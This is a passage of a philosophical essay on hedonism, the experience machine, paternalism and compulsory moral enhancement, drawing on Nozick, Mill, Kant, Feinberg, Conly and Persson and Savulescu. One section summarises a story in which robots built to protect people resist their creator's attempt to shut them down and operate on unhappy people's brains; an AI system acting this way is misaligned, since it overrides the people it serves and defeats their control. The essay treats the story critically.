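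De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to people who find meaning in the virtual world Second Life. They too mostly deal with other real people, which someone alone in the tank cannot do.

Rowland's result favours Nozick, but it is less decisive than it looks because the survey had no option for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. Rowland replies that participants had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that the two lives were equally good. Another difficulty is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that hedonism is true, and thinks that if hedonism is false, reality would add 5 units of wellbeing. If both lives contain 100 units of happiness, her expected wellbeing is 100 in the machine and 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 100.5 in reality. She should choose reality even though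 she is nearly a hedonist. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call this the freebie problem.

Rowland explains the whole pattern well by saying that many people value both reality and pleasure but give pleasure more weight. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly reads the answers as judgements about trade-offs. If that is right, a pluralist about wellbeing could still think the machine best for someone whose real life is miserable. Nozick allowed for this when he said that the question was not whether the machine beats a life of torture.

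In a 2018 survey, the closest to the water-supply case, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered people either a machine that would make the rest of their lives almost entirely pleasurable or a pill with a similar effect on their feelings. Only 29% accepted the machine, but 53% accepted the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these are different questions, because the pill leaves people's perception of the world alone and changes only whether their feelings suit it. That difference makes the survey more useful for judging the water supply, because it suggests that much of the resistance to the machine is resistance to losing contact with the real world, which the water drinkers keep. But the participants were choosing for themselves, and someone who would take the pill might still object to having it put in her tap water without her consent.

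Kelly Inglis asked about a whole world instead of one life. She described a future in which every sentient being receives constant pure pleasure from a machine, with no simulated world, and asked students at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes. Her question did not separate how good the future is from whether we should pursue it, and some students may have pictured the pleasure as boring or squalid.

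Surveys of this kind can't establish the fourth step of Nozick's argument. Most people care about wealth, but it doesn't follow that wealth is good in itself. Likewise, if bias explains why people prefer reality, that removes one reason to think reality is valuable, but it doesn't show that reality is worthless.

### Hedonist replies

Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the pursuit of pleasure shapes all our desires, including our desire for reality. A child might learn to care about the truth because false beliefs often lead to disappointment, and keep caring about it even when a false belief would do no harm. If she later refused to enter the experience machine, her refusal would reflect a desire she had formed through pursuing pleasure, and would be no evidence that truth is good for her.

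This explains where the desire might have come from, but a desire that grew out of pleasure can still be for something else. A man who took up the cello because he enjoyed it may now want to play well even on days when he hates practising. Silverstein could answer that the history of the desire makes it poor evidence of value. But he would need that history to be true in every case, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who turn down the more pleasant option are a counterexample, unless we credit them with an unconscious desire for pleasure. It is easier to believe the weaker claim that dread of being plugged in influences some of the refusals.

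Roger Crisp, who is also a hedonist, addressed a harder version of the argument in 2006. He compared two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries. In the other, she is in a machine that gives her the experience of doing so. Most of us think the first life is better for her, and neither status quo bias nor fear of malfunction explains why. Crisp answers that our respect for accomplishment may go back to ancestors who praised whatever helped the group survive, and that we still praise accomplishment but have forgotten the original purpose.

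Perhaps so, but natural selection also explains why we like pleasure, and Crisp doesn't conclude that pleasure is worthless. He could say that we know pleasure is good by feeling it, without needing a theory about our ancestors. That is a fair reply, but it supports only the claim that pleasure is good, not the claim that nothing else is. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have a better response to the identical lives, which is that the real novelist contributes something to the world. We may be admiring her contribution and mistaking it for a benefit to her. The deceived father is harder to explain this way, because he lacks other people's love, and it is natural to think that this is a loss to *him*.

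Ben Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) surveys the main criticisms of Nozick's argument and suggests that even a hedonist could refuse the machine. Bramble argues that computers are too crude to provide the full pleasures of love and friendship, and that a machine that wipes enough memory to make its illusions convincing might end the user's life and start somebody else's. The first objection contradicts Nozick's stipulation that the machine gets these pleasures right. The second is a more serious objection to the tank, though Nozick presumably meant the same person to survive. Neither objection applies to the water supply case, where the drinkers keep their memories and love real people.

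Bramble also questions whether desire theories can explain why life in the experience machine would be bad for us. They seem to explain it for most people, who want to live in reality. But some people would love to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that the machine is best for them. Anyone who thinks plugging in would be bad even for these people needs an objective list theory, or something close to it.

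### Mill's higher pleasures

In *Utilitarianism*, published in the 1860s, Mill proposed a test for deciding which pleasures are higher. One pleasure is of higher quality than another if nearly everyone who knows both would keep it even if it came with more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other. This is why he thought it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied".

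The test also deals with the long-lived oyster, which Kraut (2024) names after the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. If a human enjoys 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 90 years, and the oyster enjoys 1 unit a year, the oyster's total exceeds hers after 90,000 years. On Mill's view, the oyster's pleasure never outweighs hers if her pleasures are of the higher kind.

Nozick thought nobody had yet adequately drawn Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. He also asked how much higher the higher pleasures are and whether some amount of a lower pleasure could outweigh them. More importantly, a hedonist who adopts the distinction still thinks that only pleasure matters, and the experience machine can supply the pleasure of reading Shakespeare or even of being Shakespeare. So Mill can object to an oyster's life or to constant bliss from electrical stimulation, but not to a life in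 the machine filled with higher pleasures. If the people Mill relies on to judge pleasures would rather write real plays than simulated ones, they must care about something other than the quality of the pleasure.

### Wanting more than happiness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, gave up the search for a single good in his 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He recalls telling the futurist Gregory Stock that he would refuse a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery. Stock answered that the pill would be far more fun than real science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said it was why he would make sure never to take one.

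He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody delights in it. He also wants art, love and freedom, and sees no reason why they should all reduce to one thing. He says he would be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless simulated characters, even if they never realised what the characters were.

A hedonist will reply, correctly, that this is a report of one man's preferences. But she still has to explain why someone who wants many things should regard all but one of those desires as mistaken. The essay is also mainly about what would make the future good, and only partly about wellbeing, so Yudkowsky could grant that the people with simulated lovers are as well off as anyone can be and still think their world worse than ours.

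### Mustapha Mond and the Savage

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the World State grows people in bottles, conditions them to like the work it needs them to do, and supplies the drug soma for whatever unhappiness remains. John, called the Savage, grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. Near the end of the novel, he argues about this system with Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers.

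Mond admits that the exchange involved losses. Tragedy is gone, because nobody can write *Othello* for people who have never known instability or strong passion. The state tightly restricts science, and Mond keeps the Bible locked in his safe. Family, romantic love and occasions for heroism are gone too. Mond himself was a gifted physicist who gave up his research to become a Controller rather than be exiled to an island.

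He thinks the exchange is fair because people now get what they want and never want what they can't get. They are healthy and do not fear death. He adds that people accepted control willingly after the Nine Years' War, since truth and beauty mean little to people being bombed with anthrax. He also cites an experiment in which the Controllers filled Cyprus with 22,000 members of the cleverest caste and left them to govern themselves. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

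John says he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond answers that John is claiming the right to be unhappy. John claims that right and everything Mond lists as coming with it, including disease, hunger and constant fear of tomorrow.

Mond is hard to refute because he is not obviously a hedonist. He knows that what he gave up was valuable, so listing the goods his citizens lack doesn't answer him. He holds something like Rowland's mixed view, on which other things matter but happiness matters more, and he adds that a stable society cannot have both. A pluralist has to argue that he gave up too much for happiness and stability.

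She can first question whether the sacrifice was necessary. Huxley invented the Cyprus experiment, and it shows only that a population bred and conditioned to expect superior work will fight over who does the rest. In his 1946 foreword, Huxley regretted giving John a choice only between an insane utopia and a primitive village, and said he would now add a third, sane community. She can also point out that Mond's citizens want so little because the state has shaped their wants, which makes it much less impressive that they get everything they want.

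Earlier in the argument, Mond explains that everyone receives a monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenalin, giving them the physical effects of fear and rage with none of the inconveniences. John says he likes the inconveniences. Nozick made the same point about doing things forty years later, with the experience machine. But John's story also shows that a life with danger and real passion can still go terribly. He goes to live alone in a lighthouse, whips himself, and finally hangs himself.

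### Happiness that leaves the rest of life in place

The agent in the water takes away much less than soma and the society of *Brave New World* do. Suppose the drinkers keep their jobs and friends, go on learning, write their own novels, and believe nothing false. Then almost none of Nozick's objections to the experience machine apply, and an objective-list theorist who cares about knowledge, work and friendship has to admit that the drinkers still have all three.

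Nozick's later writing suggests two complaints that survive. One is about how happiness changes over a life. If one woman's happiness climbs steadily from 2 to 8 over her lifetime and another's falls just as steadily from 8 to 2, their totals are the same. Most of us would still choose the rising life, and Nozick thought we would give up some happiness to get it. A drinker's permanent contentment stays level. But he conceded that a much larger total might change the choice, and the agent would presumably provide one for most people. The complaint has almost no force for someone with chronic depression.

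The other complaint is that happiness should fit the life it belongs to. Nozick wanted "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". Someone whose contentment comes from a drink may have a life that deserves it, but she would be just as content if it didn't. The widow's objection to a drug that lifts her grief therefore applies here to everything that might ever go wrong.

A pill that changed people's attachments would avoid even that problem, provided the new feelings suited the new attachments. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, describes such a pill and stipulates that the man who takes it will have accurate beliefs about his place in the world and be better off on every general measure of subjective wellbeing, including the overall satisfaction of his preferences. He loses only some of what he cares about now. Nobody can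 object that he is living in an illusion, so any objection has to come from his present values.

Using the agent in the water to change people's mood without affecting anything else is harder than it looks. Suppose a father has drunk the water for years when his daughter falls seriously ill. He knows how ill she is, drives her to hospital and sits by her bed all night, perfectly content. He has done everything a loving father would do, but she might reasonably wonder whether he loves her, because part of loving someone is being afraid for them. If friendship and love include feelings that depend on how the other person is doing, then a fixed mood damages those relationships even when nobody's behaviour changes.

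So the argument still works against permanent, level contentment, though the loss is much smaller than in the tank. Some people's misery would be bad enough to make that loss worth accepting. The argument has less force against Pearce's gradients of bliss, which would let the father feel much worse when his daughter fell ill. A pluralist and a hedonist will probably keep disagreeing about whether he would feel bad enough if his worst night were still pleasant.

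## The case against making people happy without their consent

Suppose chemists improve the agent in the water so that a father who drinks it still worries when his daughter falls ill. A pluralist may then have no objection to his life, but many people would still object if the government put the agent in his tap water without asking him. They might say that the government is treating him like a child, that his body and his life belong to him, or that officials will probably get it wrong. These are separate arguments, and only the last one fails if the agent is certain to work.

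### Kant on paternal government

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), wrote that nobody can compel him to be happy according to their own idea of other people's welfare. He imagined a government that cares for its people as a father cares for his children. Its subjects must wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if the ruler is benevolent. According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, he elsewhere used the word for a state in which the same person makes and carries out the laws. A paternal government could separate those powers and still be despotic in the sense used in *Theory and Practice*.

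His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Laws restrict people's freedom by force.
2. Only one thing justifies restricting a person's freedom, which is making it compatible with everyone else's freedom under the same law.
3. People disagree about what happiness is, and they change their minds about it, so no general law can rest on it.
4. A ruler who makes laws for the sake of happiness therefore forces his own idea of it on people, without making anyone else freer.

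The third step works well against a law that prescribes a religion or a diet, because any choice will suit some people and not others. It works less well against the agent in the water, which would make a monk and a gambler equally content without requiring them to agree. The objection therefore has to rest on the second step. The father's contentment does not make anyone else freer, and it now depends on an official's judgement and goodwill.

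Someone who thinks that governments may use force for other purposes, such as taxing people to pay for hospitals, will not accept the second step as it stands. She could also use another part of the essay against Kant, where he says that a law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would refuse now. His example is a war tax, which people have to pay even if they think the war is unnecessary. A whole people could possibly agree to be permanently content. Kant does deny that anyone can sign away all his rights and keep only duties, but the water drinkers would keep their votes and their property. His contract test therefore doesn't rule out the agent, and the principle that nobody may compel another person to be happy has to be defended without it.

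The principle is still plausible. A woman can resent her neighbour for taking her car without asking, even if she would gladly have lent it and he returned it with a full tank. She has lost nothing, but he acted as if her answer did not matter. A government that doses the father also acts as if his answer does not matter, on a question much more important than the use of a car.

### Feinberg on sovereignty over oneself

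Joel Feinberg's *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983) compares a person's authority over himself to a nation's authority over its territory. He reused much of the material in *Harm to Self* (1986). For Feinberg, a person's territory includes his body, his privacy, his property and at least the main decisions of his life, such as whom to marry and which career to follow. Others may act within it only with his consent, and his consent is sufficient if the other person is willing.

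The same principle leaves people free to make such choices for themselves. One of Feinberg's examples is a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening and gets up fresh for work. He might do more for himself and others if he spent his evenings differently, but nobody is entitled to stop him. By the same reasoning, the government may not slip the agent into an adult's water, but it may sell it to him if he understands what it does. He may then drink it and become content for life, even if he can never change his mind.

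Feinberg thought that sovereignty is all or nothing. One foreign fishing boat in a nation's waters infringes its sovereignty, just as a squadron of jets over its capital does, although the jets are more serious. If he is right, a government that adds even a tiny dose of a mild mood-improving drug to the water infringes people's sovereignty, and the small size of the dose is no defense.

He asked readers who find this absurd to imagine someone else overriding their own choice. Suppose a widow refuses the agent and would be better off with it. She may have a fact wrong, perhaps thinking the agent is poisonous. She may understand the facts and disagree about what is good for her. Or she may know that refusing is bad for her and refuse anyway, because she needs her anger for a campaign against the company that caused her husband's death. She would welcome interference only in the first case,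 where a conversation would be enough to correct her. Feinberg concluded that people who govern themselves must have a right to make mistakes.

Feinberg found it harder to judge cases where someone manipulates a person without consent in order to give that person more choices later. He compared them to dragging a man, kicking, over the border from a police state into a liberal democracy. The man becomes freer, but Feinberg thought the people who dragged him had still violated his autonomy. An agent that gave an unhappy clerk the energy to change careers without her consent would violate hers in the same way. If she were so depressed that her refusal was not voluntary, Feinberg's soft paternalism could allow treatment, though whether compelled psychiatric treatment helps patients is an empirical question.

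Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, replies that no right is absolute in this way. His property rights cover his spare shirt button, but losing the button hardly matters. Likewise, a seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every choice both interfere with people for their own good, but the theocracy takes far more from them. Arneson thinks it is "fanaticism" to insist on the right when the interference is slight and the good at stake for the person is enormous.

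He also thinks Feinberg's comparison of people with nations implies more than Feinberg wanted. A nation is entitled to base its economic policy on delusions, and the United States may not send troops into Mexico to correct a false economic theory. If people are sovereign in the same sense, others must respect even their confused and ill-informed choices. But Feinberg allowed interference with choices that are not voluntary enough.

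Arneson is right that an absolute version of this right is hard to believe. Many people would give a man one harmless injection to spare him forty years of agony, even if he had knowingly accepted the agony to win a silly bet. But a right does not have to be absolute to protect people from the agent in the water, because there is no emergency and the government would be interfering with millions of people whom it could easily ask first.

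### A worse outcome or only a wrong act

Kant's and Feinberg's arguments don't require the father to be worse off. Whether he is worse off depends on how his right to run his own life relates to his wellbeing, and Feinberg listed four possible relationships.

| How the right is related to the person's good | If the agent works, is the drinker better off? | May the government impose it? |
|---|---|---|
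| The right matters only because it promotes his good | Yes | Yes |
| Overriding his choice always does him more harm than good | No | No |
| The right is basic and outranks his good | Possibly | No |
| Both matter and neither always wins | Possibly | Sometimes |

Feinberg preferred the view in the third row. He thought the second would have appealed to Mill, who wanted to oppose all paternalism and remain a utilitarian, but that Mill had not shown it to be true. Interference may always do a person some harm, but it does not follow that it always does more harm than it prevents.

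Even if autonomy is part of wellbeing, imposed contentment may still be better for someone than being left alone. Suppose the agent adds 50 units of wellbeing to a woman's life by making her content, but the government reduces her wellbeing by 30 by deciding for her. She is 20 units better off than if the government had left her alone, though 30 worse off than if she had chosen the agent herself. If the loss of autonomy reduced her wellbeing by 70 instead, she would be 20 units worse off than if she had been left alone.

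If autonomy only limits what other people may do, she gains the full 50. The government has wronged her but also benefited her. A philosopher who holds this view could add that the wrong makes the world worse without making her life worse.

The two views can have different implications for what to do afterwards. Suppose a country discovers that a dictator, now dead, permanently altered everyone's mood fifty years ago, and that an antidote exists. If autonomy is part of wellbeing and people still lack it, there is some reason to give the antidote to those who want it. But if autonomy only limits what others may do, the wrong is in the past and the antidote would only take away 50 units. Under both views, the new government may not force the antidote on anyone who is able to decide.

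Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, finds a different idea in Feinberg, that a person's own good does not count at all as a reason for limiting her liberty. This goes further than an ordinary constraint, which would forbid the government to act on the reason without denying that it is one. Suppose a compulsory vaccine benefits other people by 8 units and the recipient by 5, and its intrusion on her liberty weighs 10. The total benefit of 13 outweighs the intrusion, but if her own good doesn't count, the remaining 8 is too little to justify the vaccine. Grill rejects the doctrine on at least four grounds, and he says that none of them presupposes that people can be mistaken about their own good.

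### Mill on who knows a person's good

In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) rejected the claim that society may compel an adult for his own benefit, but he relied much more than Kant did on the likelihood of mistakes. He thought that each person cares more about his own wellbeing than almost anyone else does, and that "the most ordinary man or woman" knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. He argued that officials have to work from general assumptions, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the individual. He thought that members of the public can judge fairly well how some behaviour affects them, but are "quite as likely to be wrong as right" about what is good for somebody else.

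Planners can sincerely believe they are helping people when they are doing them great harm. *Threatening Happiness* (Magnani, 2025) gives the example of the Duchess of Sutherland, who, by Karl Marx's account, cleared about 15,000 people from land in the Scottish Highlands between 1814 and 1820 to make room for sheep, with soldiers enforcing the evictions. Magnani quotes the historian Eric Richards, who found that she and her advisers considered their plans "wise and benevolent" and were astonished when people resisted. The duchess also stood to gain from the sheep, so this is not a pure case of benevolence.

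Some invented numbers show how sure an imposer has to be. Suppose a permanent alteration gains a person 50 units of wellbeing if the imposer is right about what is good for her and costs her 200 if he is wrong. If *p* is the probability that he is right, he should expect to do more good than harm only if

50*p* > 200(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be greater than 200/250, or 80%. Now suppose that he can try the alteration for a month, reverse it if it goes badly and keep it if it goes well. If a failed trial costs her only 20, the threshold falls to 20/70, or about 29%. More generally, if the gain is *G* and the loss is *L*, he must be more than *L*/(*G* + *L*) sure.

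| | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Certainty needed | Expected result if he is 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent alteration | 50 | 200 | 80% | −75 |
| Reversible trial | 50 | 20 | 29% | +15 |

The last column is a problem for Mill. If public opinion is right about half the time, the compulsory trial is justified on these numbers, though the permanent alteration is not. He could answer that compulsion is itself harmful, even when the imposer is right. If that harm is set at 20, the thresholds rise to 88% and 57%, and the trial also fails at even odds. If the harm is small enough, however, the trial still passes.

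A trial also helps only if someone can tell whether it went badly. A woman on the agent will report at the end of the month that she is content, whatever else she has lost. It would be better to ask her after the effect wears off, while she still remembers both states. Even this may not be enough if the trial has changed her values as well as her mood, because it is unclear whether her later endorsement should count. Many alterations that look reversible in a laboratory may therefore not qualify for the 29% threshold.

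Mill's remark about general assumptions supports a different argument, which applies even when officials are right about most people. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 90 would gain 50 from the permanent agent and 10 would lose 200. Dosing everyone produces a total gain of 4,500 − 2,000 = 2,500. If the government offers the agent instead, and each person knows which group she belongs to, the total is 4,500. If people misjudge their own case 10% of the time, the offer still produces 3,850, and it does worse than dosing everyone only if they are wrong more than about 31% of the time. So the officials' confidence in the agent does not justify imposing it unless they can also show that people are bad at deciding for themselves.

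### Conly on how badly people choose

The American philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that psychologists and behavioural economists have found too many systematic errors in people's choices for us to keep valuing autonomy so highly. Gerald Dworkin's review of the book cites findings that people eat more when their food comes on larger plates, and that some judge an earthquake in California more likely than one in the United States, which is impossible because California is part of the United States.

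Conly would ban cigarettes and trans-fats, make restaurants reduce their portions, increase compulsory saving and limit how much debt people can run up. She compares these measures to stopping a friend who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She says we should grab his arm if he will not listen. She thinks many smokers are in a similar position, since most of them wish they had never started. Education and high prices had helped, but about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote.

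Conly doesn't think that informing people is always enough, because there is no sharp line between knowing a fact and not knowing it. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may be able to recite the risk of injury without vividly imagining life after one. She says that for most of our lives we "sort of know" the relevant facts. She concludes that the only way to tell whether paternalism is acceptable is to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, including the psychological burden on the people whom the law restricts.

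Dworkin objects that health and long life are not always what people want most. He mentions Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions and pregnant women who risk death for the chance of a healthy baby. Conly also argues that if Mill valued liberty as part of happiness, he should have accepted restricting it in some cases to promote it overall. Dworkin replies that we can take a value seriously by honouring it instead of promoting it. Suppose an official could stop a gang from drugging five people by drugging one innocent bystander. He should drug the bystander if his duty is to promote autonomy, but he should refuse if his duty is to honour it, even though more people will then lose their autonomy.

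This is a good reply to the claim that Mill was inconsistent, but it gives people who don't already value liberty in that way no reason to respect it. Conly's argument is strongest for people who care mainly about the results of their choices. But even they can't conclude that governments would choose well just because citizens choose poorly, since Conly herself says that all people have the weaknesses responsible. She uses this point to deny that any group is entitled to rule the others. It also means that officials have the same weaknesses, although they can take more time and consult more evidence.

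### From banning cigarettes to altering minds

Conly's argument, as she states it, does not extend to altering people's values. She wants people to "end up where we want to be". *Against autonomy* (2014), a review in *Contemporary Political Theory*, calls her position "means-only paternalism", in which the government does not tell people what their goals should be. A ban on cigarettes helps a smoker who wants to live to see her grandchildren. If the government instead made her stop caring about her grandchildren, it could not claim to be helping her reach her goals.

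Altering mood is a harder case. In the BBC poll described earlier, most people said they would refuse a happiness drug, yet most also wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness. A follower of Conly could say that many of them want to be happy but would refuse the drug out of habit or squeamishness. They might only "sort of know" what lifelong contentment would be like. If so, putting the drug in the water would help them get what they want, as a cigarette ban helps smokers.

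Some of them may be making that mistake, but the poll does not show it. A woman can consistently want a happier country with better hospitals and shorter working hours without wanting a chemical to make her happy about the hospitals it already has. Dworkin's point about health also applies, because contentment may be only one of the things she wants.

The two policies also differ in how sure the government can be and in what happens if it is wrong. Researchers have studied smoking for decades, so officials can be far more than 80% sure that it is bad for most smokers. If they are wrong, smokers lose a pleasure and complain, and a later government can repeal the ban. Nobody has comparable evidence about an agent that makes people content for life, and the people who drink it may be unable to complain. Someone who rejects everything Kant and Feinberg said about rights could therefore support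 Conly's bans and still oppose the agent.

Conly also objects to "nudges", small changes in how officials present choices, because they manipulate people and still leave them free to choose badly. The agent would be more manipulative than any nudge, but it would work. So only her objection to manipulation would apply to it, and she doesn't value autonomy enough for that objection to be decisive.

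### Why well-meaning rulers may not stop

In his 1949 essay "The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment", the British writer C. S. Lewis opposed reformers who wanted to treat criminals instead of punishing them. He worried that the aim of helping someone would replace every other limit on what we may do to him. If a thief deserves two years in prison, the authorities must then release him, but if they are curing him, they can hold him until experts say he is well. The same reasoning would let them treat anyone whose opinions they regard as an illness. Lewis thought that a tyranny "sincerely exercised for the good of its victims may be the most oppressive" kind, because a robber baron may tire or have enough money, while people who torment us for our own good do so with a clear conscience.

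This is historically doubtful, since cruel and greedy rulers have often not stopped either. A sincere ruler will also want to know if he is hurting people, which gives him a reason to stop that a greedy ruler lacks, but he can find out only if they can tell him. Practical Ethics' *Can it be morally wrong to make people happy?*, a 2014 post on an Oxford blog, points out that persistent unhappiness pushes people to leave bad jobs and relationships. It describes preliminary results from rural Kenya, where farmers who regularly counted their blessings were happier than those who did not, and raises the concern that such exercises could weaken people's motivation to seek social change. The farmers could still see that they were poor and object to it, but people whose mood never falls might feel no need to object, which was Corjescu's worry about the happiness pill.

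In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to protect people end up operating on the brains of those who are unhappy. The robots, called humanoids, arrive in a small American town with orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They do all the work, and they stop people from driving cars or using sharp tools because people can hurt themselves. The main character, Underhill, sees his daughter give up the violin because she can never play as well as the humanoids. His lodger, Sledge, built the humanoids after his inventions had led to a terrible war on his own planet. Sledge tries to shut them down and fails. They then operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, believing that his memory of inventing them was a delusion caused by a tumour. Underhill realises what the humanoids do to unhappy people and hurriedly assures them that he is perfectly happy.

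The story is fiction and can't show that real paternalists would go so far. Conly has an answer to the humanoids' early rules, because people who want to play the violin or drive a car have goals of their own, and giving these up might well be worse for them than the occasional accident. The operations are harder for her to answer. Her main safeguard against excessive bans is that the misery they cause counts against them, but the humanoids remove that misery by surgery. Once a government can do that easily, almost any ban could pass a test based only on how people feel about it. Conly could reply that the government must also count the goals people had before the operation, but she would then need to explain why those goals should still count for someone who no longer has them.

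## The case for compulsory moral improvement

In every case so far, the people whose minds were changed also stood to benefit. Moral enhancement means changing people biologically to make their motives or conduct morally better, and its advocates want it mainly for the sake of others. Suppose the chemists invent a second agent that makes people kinder and fairer. A ruthless landlord who drinks it may end up poorer and no happier, but his tenants will be better off.

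The argument for giving it to the landlord is therefore not hard paternalism, and Mill's objection to compelling an adult for his own benefit does not apply. Mill allowed society to use force to prevent harm to others. But he was thinking of what people do, whereas the agent would change what the landlord cares about, even though he may never have broken a law.

### Persson and Savulescu's argument

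The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu first made this case in 2008 and developed it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, give a summary, which goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings evolved in small groups with simple tools, so our altruism and sense of justice mostly favour people close to us.
2. Technology now lets a few people do immense harm. In the last century a handful of states acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world, and in this one biological weapons and other technologies may give perhaps millions of people that power.
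3. In a population of billions, somebody will want to use it.
4. Moral education is too slow to prevent this. We have improved far less since Confucius and Socrates than our weapons have.
5. Altruism and the sense of justice have a partly biological basis, so biological treatments could in principle strengthen them.
6. We should therefore look for such treatments urgently, alongside the traditional methods.

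In 2008 they added that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) explains that they thought the people most likely to cause a catastrophe would be the least likely to volunteer. It also notes that their more recent work has moved away from compulsion. They admit that a treatment may not be found in time to help.

Their evidence for the fifth step includes similarities between identical twins and the claim that women are on average more altruistic than men. They suggest a treatment might make men more like women in this respect. But identical twins usually share an upbringing as well as their genes, and boys and girls are often raised differently, so neither observation is strong evidence by itself.

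In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the British philosopher John Harris (2010) challenges an assumption behind the second step, that it is much easier to harm people than to help them. He gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 jumped on a fellow passenger trying to blow up a plane near Detroit and probably saved everyone on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those lives only because somebody had put them in danger, while most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. They compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only if nearly every card stays in place and falls if anyone removes one. This seems right, and their argument needs only a modest version of the asymmetry, since an attacker has to succeed only once while everyone else has to stop every attempt.

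To illustrate how demanding that is with invented numbers, suppose a million people are able to release a deadly engineered virus, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. If *N* people act independently, each with chance *q*, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which here is about 63% in any given year.

| | Risk in one year | Risk over a century |
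|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the treatment | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Everyone takes it and becomes 99% less likely to attack | 1% | 63% |
| Everyone takes it and becomes 99.99% less likely to attack | 0.01% | 1% |
| 99% of people volunteer, but everyone dangerous refuses | 63% | Almost 100% |

The best reason for compulsion is that voluntary moral enhancement would not reduce this risk if the dangerous people all refused, however many others accepted. But there is also a reason not to rely on moral enhancement at all. Even if a treatment made everybody 99% less likely to attack, the virus would still probably get out within a century. The risk depends almost entirely on the number of people with access (*N*) multiplied by each person's chance of attacking (*q*). Reducing the number with access from a million to a hundred would therefore do as much good as making everybody 99.99% less likely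 to attack, without changing anyone's character.

Persson and Savulescu think the spread of destructive power almost certainly can't be undone. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), is more hopeful about politics. He argues that war, terrorism and climate change come largely from economic and political inequality and from institutions that reward selfishness, and that societies have often dealt with such threats without drugs. He also asks why people too immoral to handle nuclear weapons could be trusted with a drug that alters motives, since an authoritarian government could more easily use it to make its citizens docile. Persson and Savulescu could answer that we may have to take that risk if politics fails, but they would then need to show that the drug would be harder to misuse than the weapons.

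### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined a computer that monitors everybody's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It intervenes only when somebody is about to do something gravely wrong, such as murder or torture. A man about to decide to kill his brother changes his mind or forgets the idea. The machine does not intervene if he only wants to cheat on his taxes, because its inventors think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent a greater evil.

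They don't count this as moral enhancement, since the man's motives are no better than before. The kindness agent alters values, while the God Machine mostly leaves them as they are and blocks certain decisions. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment and what they reveal* questions whether the idea makes sense, given how beliefs, desires and intentions depend on one another. If the man still hates his brother and believes that killing him would bring an inheritance, he will presumably form the same intention a minute later. The machine would have to keep erasing the intention or change the hatred too.

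Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, accept that the machine removes people's freedom to murder, and even their ability to do it. The law removes only the freedom, since anyone willing to risk prison can still break it. But they deny that the machine makes people who never try to murder anyone act less freely. Suppose a woman decides to stay in a room, not knowing that the door is locked. She stays freely, because the lock played no part in her decision. Similarly, a man who considers killing his brother and rejects the idea for his own reasons deserves full credit, even though the machine would have stopped him.

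Harris compares living under the machine to selling oneself into slavery, and objects that nobody could learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from petty theft. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who asks in Dostoevsky's novel why anyone should need to know good and evil if that knowledge requires a child to be tortured. This is a strong reply to Harris, because the child gains nothing from whatever the torturer learns.

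Sparrow's better objection is that a machine able to change people's decisions takes away their freedom altogether, whether or not it ever acts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a kind master lets his slave do as he likes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he wanted. Likewise, a machine that can change one decision could change any of them.

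Whether he is right depends on who could change the machine's instructions. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the borderline cases, but that the machine should stop the assembly's members from ever permitting the torture or killing of innocent people. That would limit the assembly's power over everyone else, but it would also mean that nobody could correct a mistake in the permanent prohibitions, and people disagree about what those should be. Someone who thinks abortion kills an innocent person would want the machine to prevent it, and many others would regard that as tyranny.

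### The freedom to fall

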